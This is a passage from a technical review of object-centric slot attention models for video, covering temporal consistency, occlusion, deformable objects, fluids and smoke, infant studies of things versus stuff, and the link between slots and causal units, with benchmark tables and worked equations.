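### Learning from motion without flow

Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023), in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, removed the need for flow and hints. Their model, VideoSAUR, uses pretrained features to work out roughly where each patch goes. It computes the cosine similarity $A_{ij}$ between patch $i$ in the current frame and patch $j$ in a frame $k$ steps later, then turns each row of similarities into probabilities:

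$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{A_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{n:\,A_{in}\ge0}e^{A_{in}/\tau}}\quad\text{if } A_{ij}\ge0,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The decoder has to predict these probabilities from the current slots. This is easier if patches that move together share a slot.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much the task depends on motion and how much on appearance. Suppose a patch on a ball has a similarity of 0.9 to the ball's new position, 0.7 to another ball and less than zero to everything else. With $\tau=0.1$ the two probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, so the model mainly has to follow the ball. With $\tau=1$ they are 0.55 and 0.45, so it mostly has to predict which patches look alike. Zadaianchuk and colleagues got the best results by balancing the two. Similarity also gives the model something to learn from when nothing moves.

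The comparison includes STEVE, a 2022 video model with a transformer decoder, and a pattern of blocks that is the same for every video. Each cell lists FG-ARI, then mBO.

| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed blocks | 24.2 / 11.1 | 36.0 / 16.5 | 24.0 / 14.9 |
| SAVi | 22.2 / 13.6 | 42.8 / 16.0 | 11.1 / 12.7 |
| STEVE | 36.1 / 26.5 | 50.6 / 26.6 | 20.0 / 20.9 |
| VideoSAUR | 64.8 / 38.9 | 73.9 / 35.6 | 39.5 / 29.1 |

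On YouTube-VIS, both older models had a lower FG-ARI than the fixed blocks. VideoSAUR did much better, but it also had pretrained features, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from motion. Zadaianchuk and colleagues also found that adding DINOSAUR's feature reconstruction loss helped on real videos.

VideoSAUR's loss does not require a slot to keep the same object, and *Better Slots, Better Worlds* notes that users may have to match its slots across frames afterwards. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024) introduced SlotContrast, which makes consistency part of the training. For slot $i$ at time $t$, its contrastive loss has the form

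$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(s_t^i,\,s_{t+1}^i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(s_t^i,\,s_{t+1}^j)/\tau}},$$

where $j$ runs over all slots of all videos in the training batch. The loss is low when a slot resembles its own next state more than any other slot. Including other videos rules out a shortcut. A model could give each slot a permanent tag, such as "slot 3", but every video has a slot 3, so the tag would not tell them apart.

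*Dual-State Slot Attention* compared several video models with the same encoder and resolution. The last row is its own method, explained in the part on occlusion below.

| Model | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mIoU | MOVi-D FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS FG-ARI | YouTube-VIS mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 53.3 | 14.8 | 40.0 | 49.2 | 29.7 |
| SlotContrast | 59.9 | 25.8 | 63.9 | 49.4 | 32.8 |
| SmoothSA | 69.0 | 30.2 | 70.5 | 63.0 | 38.3 |
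| Dual-state | 67.6 | 27.5 | 81.2 | 70.1 | 44.7 |

SlotContrast is clearly better than VideoSAUR on the rendered videos, but on real footage its FG-ARI is almost the same. (VideoSAUR's MOVi-D score varied by 20 points between runs, and its MOVi-C score is 11 points lower here than in its own paper, so only comparisons within one table are safe.)

Models may not need video training to stay consistent. In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) computed slots from one image and decoded them against a shifted copy of it. Decoders given only the slots redrew the object in its old place. A transformer decoder also given the shifted image's features located the object in its new place, so its slots do not need to store positions.

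Sabri and colleagues therefore trained only on single images, with no loss for consistency over time. Their model reached an mBO of 62.8 on YouTube-VIS, compared with 45.8 for the dual-state model, though theirs used a larger version of DINOv2. Reusing the first frame's slots throughout a video beat earlier methods, and updating them in every frame improved the results further. This approach may confuse similar objects, such as sheep in the same flock, if a slot stores only what an object looks like.

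### Why a hidden object loses its slot

Standard slot attention updates every slot in every frame, even when its object is hidden. In the earlier worked example, the red slot was at (1.56, 0.44) and the blue slot at (0.44, 1.56) after three rounds. If the red object then covers the blue one, all four patches have the feature (2, 0). The blue slot gets only 17% of each patch, but the module divides by the slot's total weight. The weighted mean of four identical features is (2, 0) however small the weights are, so both slots move to (2, 0) and become identical. When the blue object returns, neither slot has any record of it, and the two can no longer separate.

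In the full model, the GRU slows this down but does not change its direction. The division that lets small objects update their slots as strongly as large ones in a still image also gives a full-strength update to a slot with no object. *Dual-State Slot Attention* and *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) both trace the problem to this division.

The dual-state method multiplies each normalised weight by the square root of the slot's original share of the patch. In the example, the blue slot's update shrinks from (2, 0) to (0.82, 0), while the red slot still receives (1.82, 0). The method also stores two vectors per slot, a local state and an identity state. The local state describes how the object looks in the current frame, and reconstruction trains it. The identity state changes more slowly, through a GRU that takes the local state as input, and the contrastive loss acts only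 on the identity state. Gradients from the identity losses cannot reach the local state, so training for consistency does not interfere with the description of the current frame. Letting those gradients through lowered FG-ARI on MOVi-C from 67.6 to 60.2.

The paper tests occlusion directly on 53 selected MOVi-C videos in which an object of reasonable size disappears completely and returns. Its method scored 70.1 FG-ARI, compared with 64.4 for SlotContrast and 65.0 for RandSF.Q, a model that uses the next frame's features to help predict its starting slots. The gain is modest, and the score covers all objects throughout the video, not just the one that disappeared.

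The identity and local states are also less distinct than their names suggest. When separate networks predicted later frames of YouTube-VIS videos from each state, the identity state scored 52.3 on FG-ARI and the local state 51.5.

iSEE checks explicitly whether an object is still visible. In each frame it averages a slot's largest attention weights, which gives the slot's evidence $e_t$, and compares this with the highest value so far:

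$$\hat e_t=\frac{e_t}{\max_{t'<t}e_{t'}}.$$

In the example, the blue slot's share drops from 78% of each blue feature in the third round to 17% once the object disappears, so its evidence falls to 22% of its earlier level. iSEE stops updating the slot's appearance when evidence near the object's last position drops below a threshold. It resumes when evidence anywhere in the frame rises above a second, higher threshold.

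Each slot has 60 numbers for appearance and 4 for position, and the two sets are updated separately. While an object is hidden, a component called the walker tracks whatever is visible at the object's last position, such as a cone placed over a ball, and shifts the stored position as far as that visible object moves. The walker learns only from where hidden objects reappear.

Paudel and colleagues tested this on LA-CATER, a set of rendered videos in which cones cover a target object and sometimes carry it away. The position scores measure how often the predicted box overlaps the true one while the target is out of sight. They are lenient, since an IoU of 0.1 to 0.3 counts as a match. The last column shows how often the target returned to its own slot after at least 4.2 seconds. All results are for a static camera.

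| Model | Extra information | Behind an object | Under a cone | Carried by a cone | Returned to its slot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAM | Boxes, identities and visibility labels | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 88.7 |
| Loci-Looped | Image of the background | 56.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 25.4 |
| SlotContrast | None | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 23.9 |
| iSEE, position frozen | None | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 | – |
| iSEE | None | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 77.5 |

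SlotContrast's FG-ARI on these videos is 94.2, so a model can score this high and still lose track of most objects that disappear for a few seconds.

The visibility check produced most of the improvement in returning objects to their slots. Adding it to SlotContrast raised the return rate over all occlusions from 32.2% to 77.6%. Separating appearance from position then lowered the rate to 71.0%, because DINOv2's features contain information about position. Using features computed without that information raised it to 82.0%, and adding the walker raised it to 86.3%. The walker helped far more with locating hidden objects, raising that score from 30.1 to 80.9.

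iSEE is much weaker on real footage. In KITTI driving videos, it returned cars to their slots after 48.4% of occlusions, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM. A slot can also switch to a similar-looking object while its own is out of sight. And holding an object's appearance fixed suits a rigid ball or cone better than a cat that walks behind a sofa and comes out curled up.

### Four ways to change shape

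"Deformable" covers several kinds of change, and they cause different problems for slots.

| Change | Example | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Articulation: rigid parts turn at joints | A walking person | One compact region whose parts move together |
| Bending: the shape changes smoothly | A rope | Stable appearance, especially the outline; there may be no fixed parts |
| Folding: one part of a surface covers another | A shirt | Stable appearance and a fixed part structure, since distant points become neighbours and some disappear |
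| Tearing: one piece becomes two | A sheet of paper | A constant number of objects |

Articulation can cause a model that relies on motion to split one object across several slots. If a walking person's legs cover 20 pixels each and swing in opposite directions at 1 pixel per frame, giving each leg its own slot lowers the flow error by $10\times4=40$. Semantic features may counteract this if they are similar across the whole person. Bending and folding are a bigger problem for a loss that keeps a slot similar to its previous state, because the slot also has to describe a new outline or the reverse side of a folded cloth. Tearing requires a new slot, and the model may not have a free one.

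Much of the evidence so far does not test objects that change shape. The MOVi datasets simulate rigid bodies, and Kipf and colleagues list their use of only rigid objects with simple physics as a limitation. LA-CATER uses geometric shapes. YouTube-VIS contains animals, but the scores above are averages over all its videos, so they do not show whether animals or people are harder to track than vehicles.

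In one clip from *Dual-State Slot Attention*, a deer walks through a forest, and SlotContrast and RandSF.Q divide its antlers, head and body inconsistently between slots. In another, a bear disappears behind a waterfall and returns, and both models again split it into changing pieces. The paper's dual-state model keeps each animal largely in one slot. But these are two chosen examples, and occlusion could explain the failures just as well as changing shape could.

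### What Physion shows about cloth

Cloth is rare in tests of physical reasoning. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 benchmarks, and only its entry for Physion includes draping. *Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has eight simulated scenarios, one of which drops cloth over other objects. People and models see the first 1.5 seconds of a video and predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one. Half the videos end in contact, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For each scenario, 100 people judged 150 videos.

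C-SWM and OP3 learn a set of object-like vectors without labels, while RPIN learns from the objects' true bounding boxes. SVG predicts video without dividing it into objects. VGG and DeiT are image networks trained on ImageNet's labels, with a simple prediction network added. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Scenario | People | C-SWM | OP3 | RPIN | SVG | VGG | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
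| Dominoes | 69.3 | 47.1 | 47.0 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 60.1 | 66.4 |
| Support | 76.3 | 69.1 | 51.6 | 62.0 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 68.6 |
| Collide | 80.9 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| Contain | 76.7 | 55.7 | 49.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Drop | 74.4 | 57.7 | 52.6 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
| Link | 64.3 | 62.7 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 54.4 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Roll | 88.3 | 60.9 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
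| Drape (cloth) | 67.8 | 55.0 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 54.5 | 60.0 | 60.8 |

If cloth were a special weakness of object-centric models, they should fall furthest behind people on Drape. They do not. C-SWM trails people by 13 points on Drape, 26 on Collide and 27 on Roll, and both of those scenarios use rigid objects. OP3 is close to chance everywhere, and Drape is actually its best scenario. People also find cloth difficult. (Particle simulators that receive the true physical state did much better than the vision models overall, but not on Drape in every case.)

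Physion is also a poor test of whether a model can track cloth. None of these models uses slot attention, and the scenarios differ in much more than whether their objects are soft. Bear and colleagues also found that adding the vision models' predicted future states gave no better accuracy than using the observed frames alone. The scores therefore mostly reflect what a model extracted from the first 1.5 seconds, before much of the deformation that decides the outcome has happened.

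A fair test of how deformation affects slots would render the same object several times with the same texture, path and lighting, changing only its stiffness. None of the datasets discussed here does this. It is reasonable to suspect that slots fail easily when objects deform, since deformation fits poorly with several of their assumptions, but the direct evidence is weak. The evidence that slots lose track of hidden objects is much stronger, because iSEE's tests follow individual objects through measured occlusions.

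### What keypoint models store

Some models of deformable objects represent shape much more explicitly. *Actionable World Representation* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldString, a model designed for jointed, skinned and soft objects. It combines a learned reference shape with keypoints, each of which marks the same spot on the object in every frame, such as one corner of a cloth. From the keypoints' current positions, the model predicts which points in space the object occupies.

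A slot may describe the outline of a folded shirt, but slot attention does not require it to record which point on the shirt is which. WorldString keeps track of these points and stores the reference shape separately from the current pose. Three keypoints that do not lie on one line are enough to determine a rigid part's position and orientation.

For soft objects, Xu and colleagues give a bound on the error. Let $d(y)$ be how far, and in which direction, a point $y$ has moved from its place in the reference shape. Suppose every point lies within a distance $\delta$ of some keypoint, and that the displacements of any two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If $\xi$ is the keypoint nearest to $y$, then

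$$\|d(y)-d(\xi)\|\le L\|y-\xi\|\le L\delta,$$

so using the keypoint's displacement in place of the point's own gives an error of at most $L\delta$. With keypoints within 5 cm of every point and $L=0.5$, as in a gentle stretch, the error is at most 2.5 cm. Folding a cloth flat along a line moves a point at distance $r$ from the fold by $2r$. That makes $L=2$ and the bound 10 cm, so a folded cloth needs denser keypoints for the same accuracy.

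In tests on real soft objects, WorldString predicted the shapes of a doll and a cloth more accurately than a simpler method that retrieves a similar stored pose and adjusts it to the keypoints. WorldString's IoU was 82.8% for the doll and 68.7% for the cloth, compared with 61.6% and 41.9% for the simpler method. On a rope, WorldString scored slightly lower, at 78.3% compared with 79.6%.

These scores can't be compared with those of slot models, because WorldString does not have to discover the object. For real objects, it learns from several cameras that also record depth, after a segmentation model has isolated the object and a tracker has followed its points. Its reference shape also requires the object to stay in one piece. When a cloth tears, two points that were almost touching can end up far apart, so no finite $L$ satisfies the condition and the bound no longer holds.

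## What do slots do with liquids, smoke and other matter without fixed boundaries?

When a cloth tears, each piece is still cloth and could have its own slot. Water thrown from a bucket breaks into hundreds of drops and a moment later forms a single puddle. In *Dissociable cortical regions represent things and stuff in the human brain*, Paulun, Pramod and colleagues (2025) define "things" as solid objects that move as single bodies, whether rigid or soft, and "stuff" as liquids and granular materials such as sand, which deform constantly and can divide into separate masses. Smoke also fits their definition of stuff, although they did not study gases.

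Slots suit discrete objects. There is very little direct evidence on how they handle liquids, smoke and other matter without fixed boundaries, so much of the argument has to rest on the assumptions built into slots.

### Four assumptions behind a slot

A slot works best for something that has a boundary, holds together, keeps its identity over time and can be described briefly. Liquids, smoke and similar matter fit these assumptions poorly, each in a different way.

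| Assumption | Water poured from a jug into a glass | A splash that divides and rejoins | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A definite surface, though often transparent | A definite surface that changes in every frame | No edge, because the smoke gradually thins out |
| Cohesion | Holds while the stream connects jug and glass | Fails when drops break away | Fails as the smoke spreads |
| Lasting identity | The water persists but changes container | Drops merge and cannot be told apart afterwards | New smoke arrives while old smoke disperses |
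| Short description | Often possible: level, colour and the shape of the stream | Difficult with many drops | Difficult, because density and motion vary from point to point |

Poured water is the easiest case. One slot could describe the jug and another the glass, each including the water level. This description fails when the water spills. A splash of 100 drops needs about 700 numbers if each drop has a position, a velocity and a size, while each slot in the original CLEVR model held 64 numbers.

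Scores for a splash also depend on an arbitrary labeling choice. If annotators label all the water as the image's only object, FG-ARI falls from 1 to 0 when a single drop gets its own slot. If they label every drop separately, a model with 11 slots has to merge most of them.

Smoke is a problem even at a single pixel, because the pixel mixes the smoke with whatever is behind it. If the smoke is 30% opaque and has brightness 0.8, and the wall behind it has brightness 0.2, the pixel's brightness is $0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8=0.38$. This breaks compositionality, since two slots affect one pixel, but the usual decoder can still draw the pixel with mask weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The final mask, however, gives each pixel to the slot with the largest weight, so smoke less than half opaque disappears from it. The same pixel could also come from darker, thicker smoke with brightness 0.5 and 60% opacity,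 or from a plain surface of brightness 0.38. Only neighbouring pixels or other frames can help a model choose between these.

### What infants expect of sand and water

People also seem to track stuff less easily than things. Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Solimando (2002), in *Objects are individuals but stuff doesn’t count*, tested 93 eight-month-olds with three kinds of item: a rigid cone coated in sand, which looked exactly like a pile of sand when it was at rest; a soft, cloth-covered lump, which changed shape as the experimenter lowered it; and real sand, poured from a cup.

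The infants saw one item on a small stage. A screen then hid it, and the experimenter lowered or poured a second item behind the screen. Removing the screen revealed either one item or two. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect, so those who had kept track of both items should look longer at one item than at two. In a second experiment, each item was behind its own screen.

The table shows how much the preference for looking at one item grew, in seconds, compared with earlier trials in which the number was always correct. A positive value suggests that the infants noticed the missing item.

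| Item | One shared screen | Two separate screens |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid cone | +2.6 | +2.8 |
| Soft lump | −1.1 | +3.1 |
| Sand | −0.3 | −2.2 |

With one screen, infants succeeded only with the rigid cone. With separate screens, they succeeded with the soft lump but not with sand. The result for the cone with two screens was just short of statistical significance, and none of the negative values was significant. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues suggest that a shared screen may leave it unclear whether two soft lumps have merged into one. That cannot explain why infants failed with sand behind separate screens, so lack of cohesion seems to cause difficulty beyond that caused by a changing shape. Huntley-Fenner and colleagues also describe a 2000 experiment by Chiang and Wynn, in which infants of the same age could track pyramids of blocks, but not if they had first seen each pyramid come apart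 into five blocks and go back together.

Younger infants nevertheless know something about how liquids behave. In *Five-Month-Old Infants Have Different Expectations for Solids and Liquids*, Hespos, Ferry and Rips repeatedly showed infants a tilting glass that held either blue water or a blue solid that looked identical when still. The infants then saw water pour between two glasses and the solid tumble between them, and 26 of 32 looked longer at the behaviour that did not match what they had seen before. In a second experiment, a pipe either sank into the contents of the glass or rested on top, and 26 of 30 infants looked longer at the mismatch.

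Hespos and colleagues point out that experiments with screens also test memory, so a failure there doesn't necessarily mean that infants know nothing about the substance. They cite a 2000 study by Gao, Levine and Huttenlocher, in which nine-month-olds saw liquid poured into a hidden container and looked longer if the level inside had not risen. Infants may be able to expect a liquid to behave in certain ways, and to track how much of it a container holds, without treating a loose portion of it as an individual, which would reconcile the results.

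Researchers often use object files to explain how infants track objects, and Locatello and colleagues likened slots to object files. The sand results therefore suggest that the human system most like a set of slots is also poor at tracking substances like sand. This is only an analogy, but it makes it less obvious that a slot model should give a pile of sand its own slot.

Adults' brains may handle things and stuff separately. Paulun and colleagues scanned 28 people as they watched things (rigid and soft objects) and stuff (liquids and grains) move down stairs, hit obstacles or slide around in a container. Two large brain systems, one involved in seeing shape and the other in judging physical events, responded to all four materials. Within or next to each system, some areas responded more to things and others more to stuff. They compare this to physics software, which usually represents solids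 as meshes (surfaces made of connected points) and fluids as particles, but the scans don't show whether the brain uses anything like meshes and particles. Hespos, Götz and Grootswagers (2025), in *A world of things and stuff*, suggest checking whether a similar distinction emerges in image and video models.

### SlotPi on simulated flow

Wan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SlotPi*, present a slot-based model that predicts objects, fluids and the two together. It first extracts slots from video with an existing model, a relative of SAVi, and then predicts how they will change. One part of the predictor borrows the form of Hamilton's equations, which derive motion from a system's total energy $H$:

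$$\dot Q=\frac{\partial H}{\partial P},\qquad \dot P=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial Q}.$$

In mechanics, $Q$ stands for positions and $P$ for momenta. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the first equation gives its velocity and the second gives the force that pulls it back. SlotPi computes $Q$, $P$ and $H$ from the slots with attention layers, takes a small step forward in time, and adds the output of a second predictor that can account for effects such as friction. Training compares predicted slots and images with the real ones, but does not check whether $H$ matches the physical energy.

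To test fluids alone, Wan and colleagues used simulated flows that obey the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. Each frame had 64 × 64 grid points. They trained on 30 flows and tested on 10. They compared SlotPi with two common networks for such data: U-Net, which combines coarse and fine views of an image, and the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which works partly on the image's wave patterns.

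| Model | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Time the prediction stays close to the true flow (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotPi | 0.28 | 0.19 | 9.0 |
| U-Net | 0.44 | 0.32 | 7.5 |
| FNO | 0.83 | 0.64 | 2.7 |

SlotPi is clearly the best of the three, but this version contains no object slots. Wan and colleagues replaced them with 1,024 tokens (vectors), one for each patch of 2 × 2 grid points, "since no objects are present". Each token has a fixed location, so tokens do not compete for parts of the image and the model does no object discovery.

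The usual bottleneck is missing too. With 512 numbers per token, the model uses 524,288 numbers to describe 4,096 grid points.

The result therefore shows that SlotPi's predictor works well on a grid of patches, not that slots can represent a fluid. Wan and colleagues mention in their appendix that they considered storing the fluid in all the slots or only in the background slots, but they report no results for either. They also report no fluid test without the Hamiltonian part, so it is unclear how much that part helped. On CLEVRER, where the objects are rigid, SlotPi had an FG-ARI of 66.1, compared with 64.6 for a similar model without the Hamiltonian part.

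### Objects floating on water

In the other fluid experiment, which did use slots, Wan and colleagues filmed three to five blocks and other small objects floating in containers and on lakes, sometimes with dyed water. They trained a model with six slots of 192 numbers each on 603 videos and tested it on 25.

The slot extractor separated the floating objects well despite strong reflections on the water, with an FG-ARI of 96.6 and a foreground mIoU of 84.6. The next table gives scores for the masks in predicted future frames, where SlotPi beat two earlier slot-based predictors.

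| Model | FG-ARI | Foreground mIoU | Whole-image ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | 67.6 | 52.3 | 63.7 |
| STATM | 72.9 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| SlotPi | 77.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 |

The water counts as background, so the two foreground scores cover only the floating objects. Whole-image ARI includes the water, but only as part of one large region. A slot could score well by covering that whole region without encoding anything about currents or waves.

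The water affects how the objects move, and in one clip SlotPi correctly predicts that a floating object will turn as it drifts. But a model could learn to predict this from the object's earlier motion without representing the water. When Wan and colleagues trained with fewer frames, the model wrongly predicted that slow objects would stay almost still, which is consistent with its relying on the objects' earlier motion. A better test would start the same objects with the same motion in water that flows differently and check whether the predictions differ.

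This is about as close as published work comes to testing slot discovery on a fluid. It shows that slots can find solid objects on water, which is useful but a different task. There seem to be no established results on whether a slot will cover a stream of water, track it through a splash, or separate smoke from the wall behind it. Physion does not provide them, since its scenarios include cloth but no liquids.

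### When several sources add up

Competition between slots works when most features each belong mainly to one object. Where thin smoke covers a wall, however, every feature may describe both the smoke and the wall. *When Attention Collapses* (Houba, 2026) studies a related problem in signals that are sums of several sources, such as recordings of overlapping sounds.

If one source is much stronger than the others, it dominates every token. The slots then receive similar training signals and tend to represent that same source, leaving weaker ones unrepresented. Houba calls this slot collapse. Standard slot attention does not record which parts of the input a slot already accounts for.

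Houba's remedy, evidence depletion, gives each token $\ell$ a weight $e_\ell$ that starts at 1, and then processes the slots one at a time:

1. The current slot divides its attention over the tokens, with weights
$$\alpha_\ell=\operatorname{softmax}_\ell\left(\frac{q\cdot k_\ell}{\tau\sqrt d}+\gamma\log e_\ell\right),$$
where $q$ is the slot's query, $k_\ell$ the token's key, $d$ their length, and $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The model also multiplies each token by $e_\ell$ before computing its key and value.
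2. After the slot has formed, $e_\ell$ falls to $e_\ell(1-\alpha_\ell)$ or, in a gentler version, to $e_\ell(1-\alpha_\ell^2)$, but never below a small minimum.
3. The next slot repeats the process with the new weights.

Suppose the first slot gives 0.6 of its attention to one token. The gentler version lowers that token's weight to 0.64. With $\gamma=3$, the logarithm alone then multiplies the token's attention from the next slot by $0.64^3\approx0.26$, before the softmax rescales the attention across tokens.

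The next table gives the share of mixed signals on which at least two active slots focused most strongly on the same token. The first three columns cover artificial one-dimensional signals with up to four sources, one of which is 5 to 10 times stronger than the rest. The last column covers mixtures of real sound recordings.

| Method | Sine waves | Single bumps | Mixed shapes | Everyday sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
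| Standard slot attention | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| One slot at a time, no depletion | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Depletion by $1-\alpha$ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Depletion by $1-\alpha^2$ | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Processing slots one at a time gives much worse results unless the model also lowers the weights, and results depend heavily on the form of depletion. Penalizing similar slots is another remedy for simple signals, and standard slot attention with these extra penalties reached 0.06, 0.11 and 0.06 on the three artificial sets. Depletion made a larger difference in simulated data for LISA, a planned gravitational-wave observatory, where the overlap between active slots (1 means identical attention) was 0.99 for standard slot attention, 0.67 for one slot at a time and 0.08 with depletion.

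Houba did not test the method on images. The models also learned from the true properties of each source, such as its frequency and loudness, so this was not unsupervised discovery.

Evidence depletion may also fail on smoke because it lowers a token's weight rather than subtracting the explained source from the signal. If a token contains 5 units of smoke and 1 of wall, lowering its weight to 0.4 leaves 2 units of smoke and 0.4 of wall, so smoke dominates as much as before. The method mainly sends the next slot to other tokens, which helps only if the wall is easier to detect there. Subtracting the smoke would leave the wall, but Houba avoids this because an error in the first estimate would corrupt the input for every later slot. Smoke also blocks light from the wall while adding its own, so the image is not a simple sum of the two.

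### Particles and grids

Models built for fluids usually do not represent each object as a single vector. In *Flexible Neural Representation for Physics Prediction* (Mrowca, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), each object is a collection of particles, each described by seven numbers for its position, velocity and mass. A network computes how particles affect one another and predicts where each will move next.

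Comparing every pair would take a lot of computation, since 1,000 particles form about a million ordered pairs. Mrowca and colleagues therefore arrange an object's particles in a tree. Effects pass from particles up to the groups that contain them, then between neighbours in the same group, and finally back down. The number of steps grows roughly as $N\log N$ instead of $N^2$, so 1,000 particles need about 10,000 steps.

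The model successfully predicted a drop of fluid hitting the floor and bursting. Shallow trees with small groups worked better for fluids, because most effects in a fluid are local. Pushing one side of a brick moves the whole brick, while pushing on a pool of water mainly moves the water nearby. A single vector for the whole pool may therefore not be the right unit for prediction.

But the fluid test was simple, and the model received the particles from a simulator. Mrowca and colleagues left for later work gases, objects that shatter or merge, and the task of finding particles in images. NeuroFluid (2022) took up that last task by using videos from several cameras to jointly learn particle motion and a renderer that turns particles into images.

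A grid doesn't have to track a particular bit of smoke, because each cell stays in place and stores the density or velocity of whatever is there at the moment. SlotPi's 1,024 tokens work in a similar way. But a grid has no separate entry for "the smoke", so a system that needs one must extract it from the grid afterwards.

Many simulators use particles to carry the fluid and a grid to compute its motion. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Driven Extraction of Dynamic Fluid Asset from Monocular Video with Generative 3DGS*, fit such a simulator to a video from one camera. They estimate the fluid's shape and surface motion, then adjust properties such as viscosity and the speed at which fluid enters and leaves until the simulated fluid moves like the fluid in the video. A user can then edit the fluid or continue the simulation past the end of the clip.

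### Gaussians and the problem of identity

Many recent methods represent a three-dimensional scene as a large number of Gaussians, soft coloured ellipsoids that can be rendered quickly. Methods for moving scenes commonly learn how each Gaussian shifts from frame to frame, which assumes that it stays with the same piece of matter. Zhao and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for fluids, because material keeps entering and leaving the scene and no point in one frame has a reliable match in the next.

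A simulator can track each particle because the program numbers it, but a camera records no such numbers. A smooth stream from a tap can look the same in every frame while the water in it is constantly replaced, so even a perfect outline of the stream does not show how fast the water is flowing.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SplashSplat*, give fluid elements only a temporary identity. They filmed 20 real pours and splashes with seven cameras and represented the liquid's surface with moving points called carriers, each of which generates a few Gaussians. Every carrier has a first and a last frame. Between frames, the method works as follows:

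1. It estimates a rough flow from the change in the liquid's outline and moves the carriers along it.
2. It pulls carriers that have drifted outside the new outline back towards the surface, and removes those that are too far away.
3. It adds new carriers wherever the surface has too few.

Liu and colleagues tested variants on ten of the scenes. IoU measures how closely the rendered liquid overlaps the true liquid in camera views not used for fitting.

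| Version | IoU | Average number of carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.77 | 26,700 |
| No new carriers after the start | 0.31 | 800 |
| New carriers in every frame, no movement between frames | 0.76 | 56,400 |
| Carriers follow a fluid simulator, with no correction from the video | 0.30 | 400 |

Requiring the original carriers to last through the whole splash ruins the result. Giving up identity entirely barely changes the IoU, but it takes twice as many carriers and offers no way to fill in moments between frames. So for this task, it is useful to follow a bit of liquid, but only for a short time. Video slot models usually have a fixed set of slots instead, each meant to keep the same object for the whole clip.

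Liu and colleagues ran their simulator without knowing how much liquid entered or how fast. Zhao and colleagues estimate such conditions from the video, so the simulator's poor result does not count directly against their approach.

These Gaussian methods do not discover the liquid either. SplashSplat needs a liquid mask for every camera and frame. Liu and colleagues made the first versions with SAM 3, a recent successor to Segment Anything, then corrected them by hand because it missed parts of thin streams and water seen through glass. A slot model trained without masks would probably struggle there too, since SAM 3 did despite being trained on a vast number of them. The resulting 7,000 images with masks could be used to test this. Earlier footage of real fluids is mostly of smoke, without masks, and the few real liquid datasets that Liu and colleagues list show still or boiling liquid.

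## When do slots match the units on which causes act?

A causal unit is a part of the environment that something can act on separately and that affects other parts only through definite interactions, such as a push or a flow of heat. Slot attention's reconstruction loss does not depend on actions, so its slots match causal units only when the structure of the images happens to match the causal structure. For example, a slot model may outline two blocks perfectly, but the outlines don't show whether the blocks are glued together, which affects what happens when a robot tries to pick one up.

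### Segments, latents and causal units

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe causes with a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable:

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$, and $U_i$ for everything the model leaves unexplained. An intervention replaces one equation, for example by fixing $X_i$ at a chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged. This requires independent mechanisms, meaning that changing one does not change the others and knowing one gives no information about them. Schölkopf and colleagues infer that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms. In their example, a finger moves and a cube falls. Many pixels change, but a causal description has to update only the positions of the finger and the cube.

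A visual segment is a region that looks distinct, such as the logo on a bottle. *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025) shows that Segment Anything often outlines logos, shadows and camera lenses. The logo's colour can also be a latent of image formation if it varies between pictures. But nobody can move the logo without moving the bottle, so the logo is not a causal unit for someone arranging bottles.

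Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a fork and a knife, which are statistically dependent because they often appear together. A model should still represent them separately, since a person can pick up one and leave the other.

### Two blocks, glued or loose

Slot identifiability concerns the latents that form an image. The following argument shows why images alone cannot always reveal causal units:

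1. A red block and a blue block lie side by side in every image. In one world they are loose, and in the other invisible glue joins them.
2. Suppose every image is equally likely in both worlds.
3. A learner that receives only images then has the same data in both worlds, so it divides them in the same way. If training is random, each division is equally likely in both worlds.
4. The loose blocks are two causal units, while the glued blocks are one.
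5. The learner is therefore wrong about at least one world.

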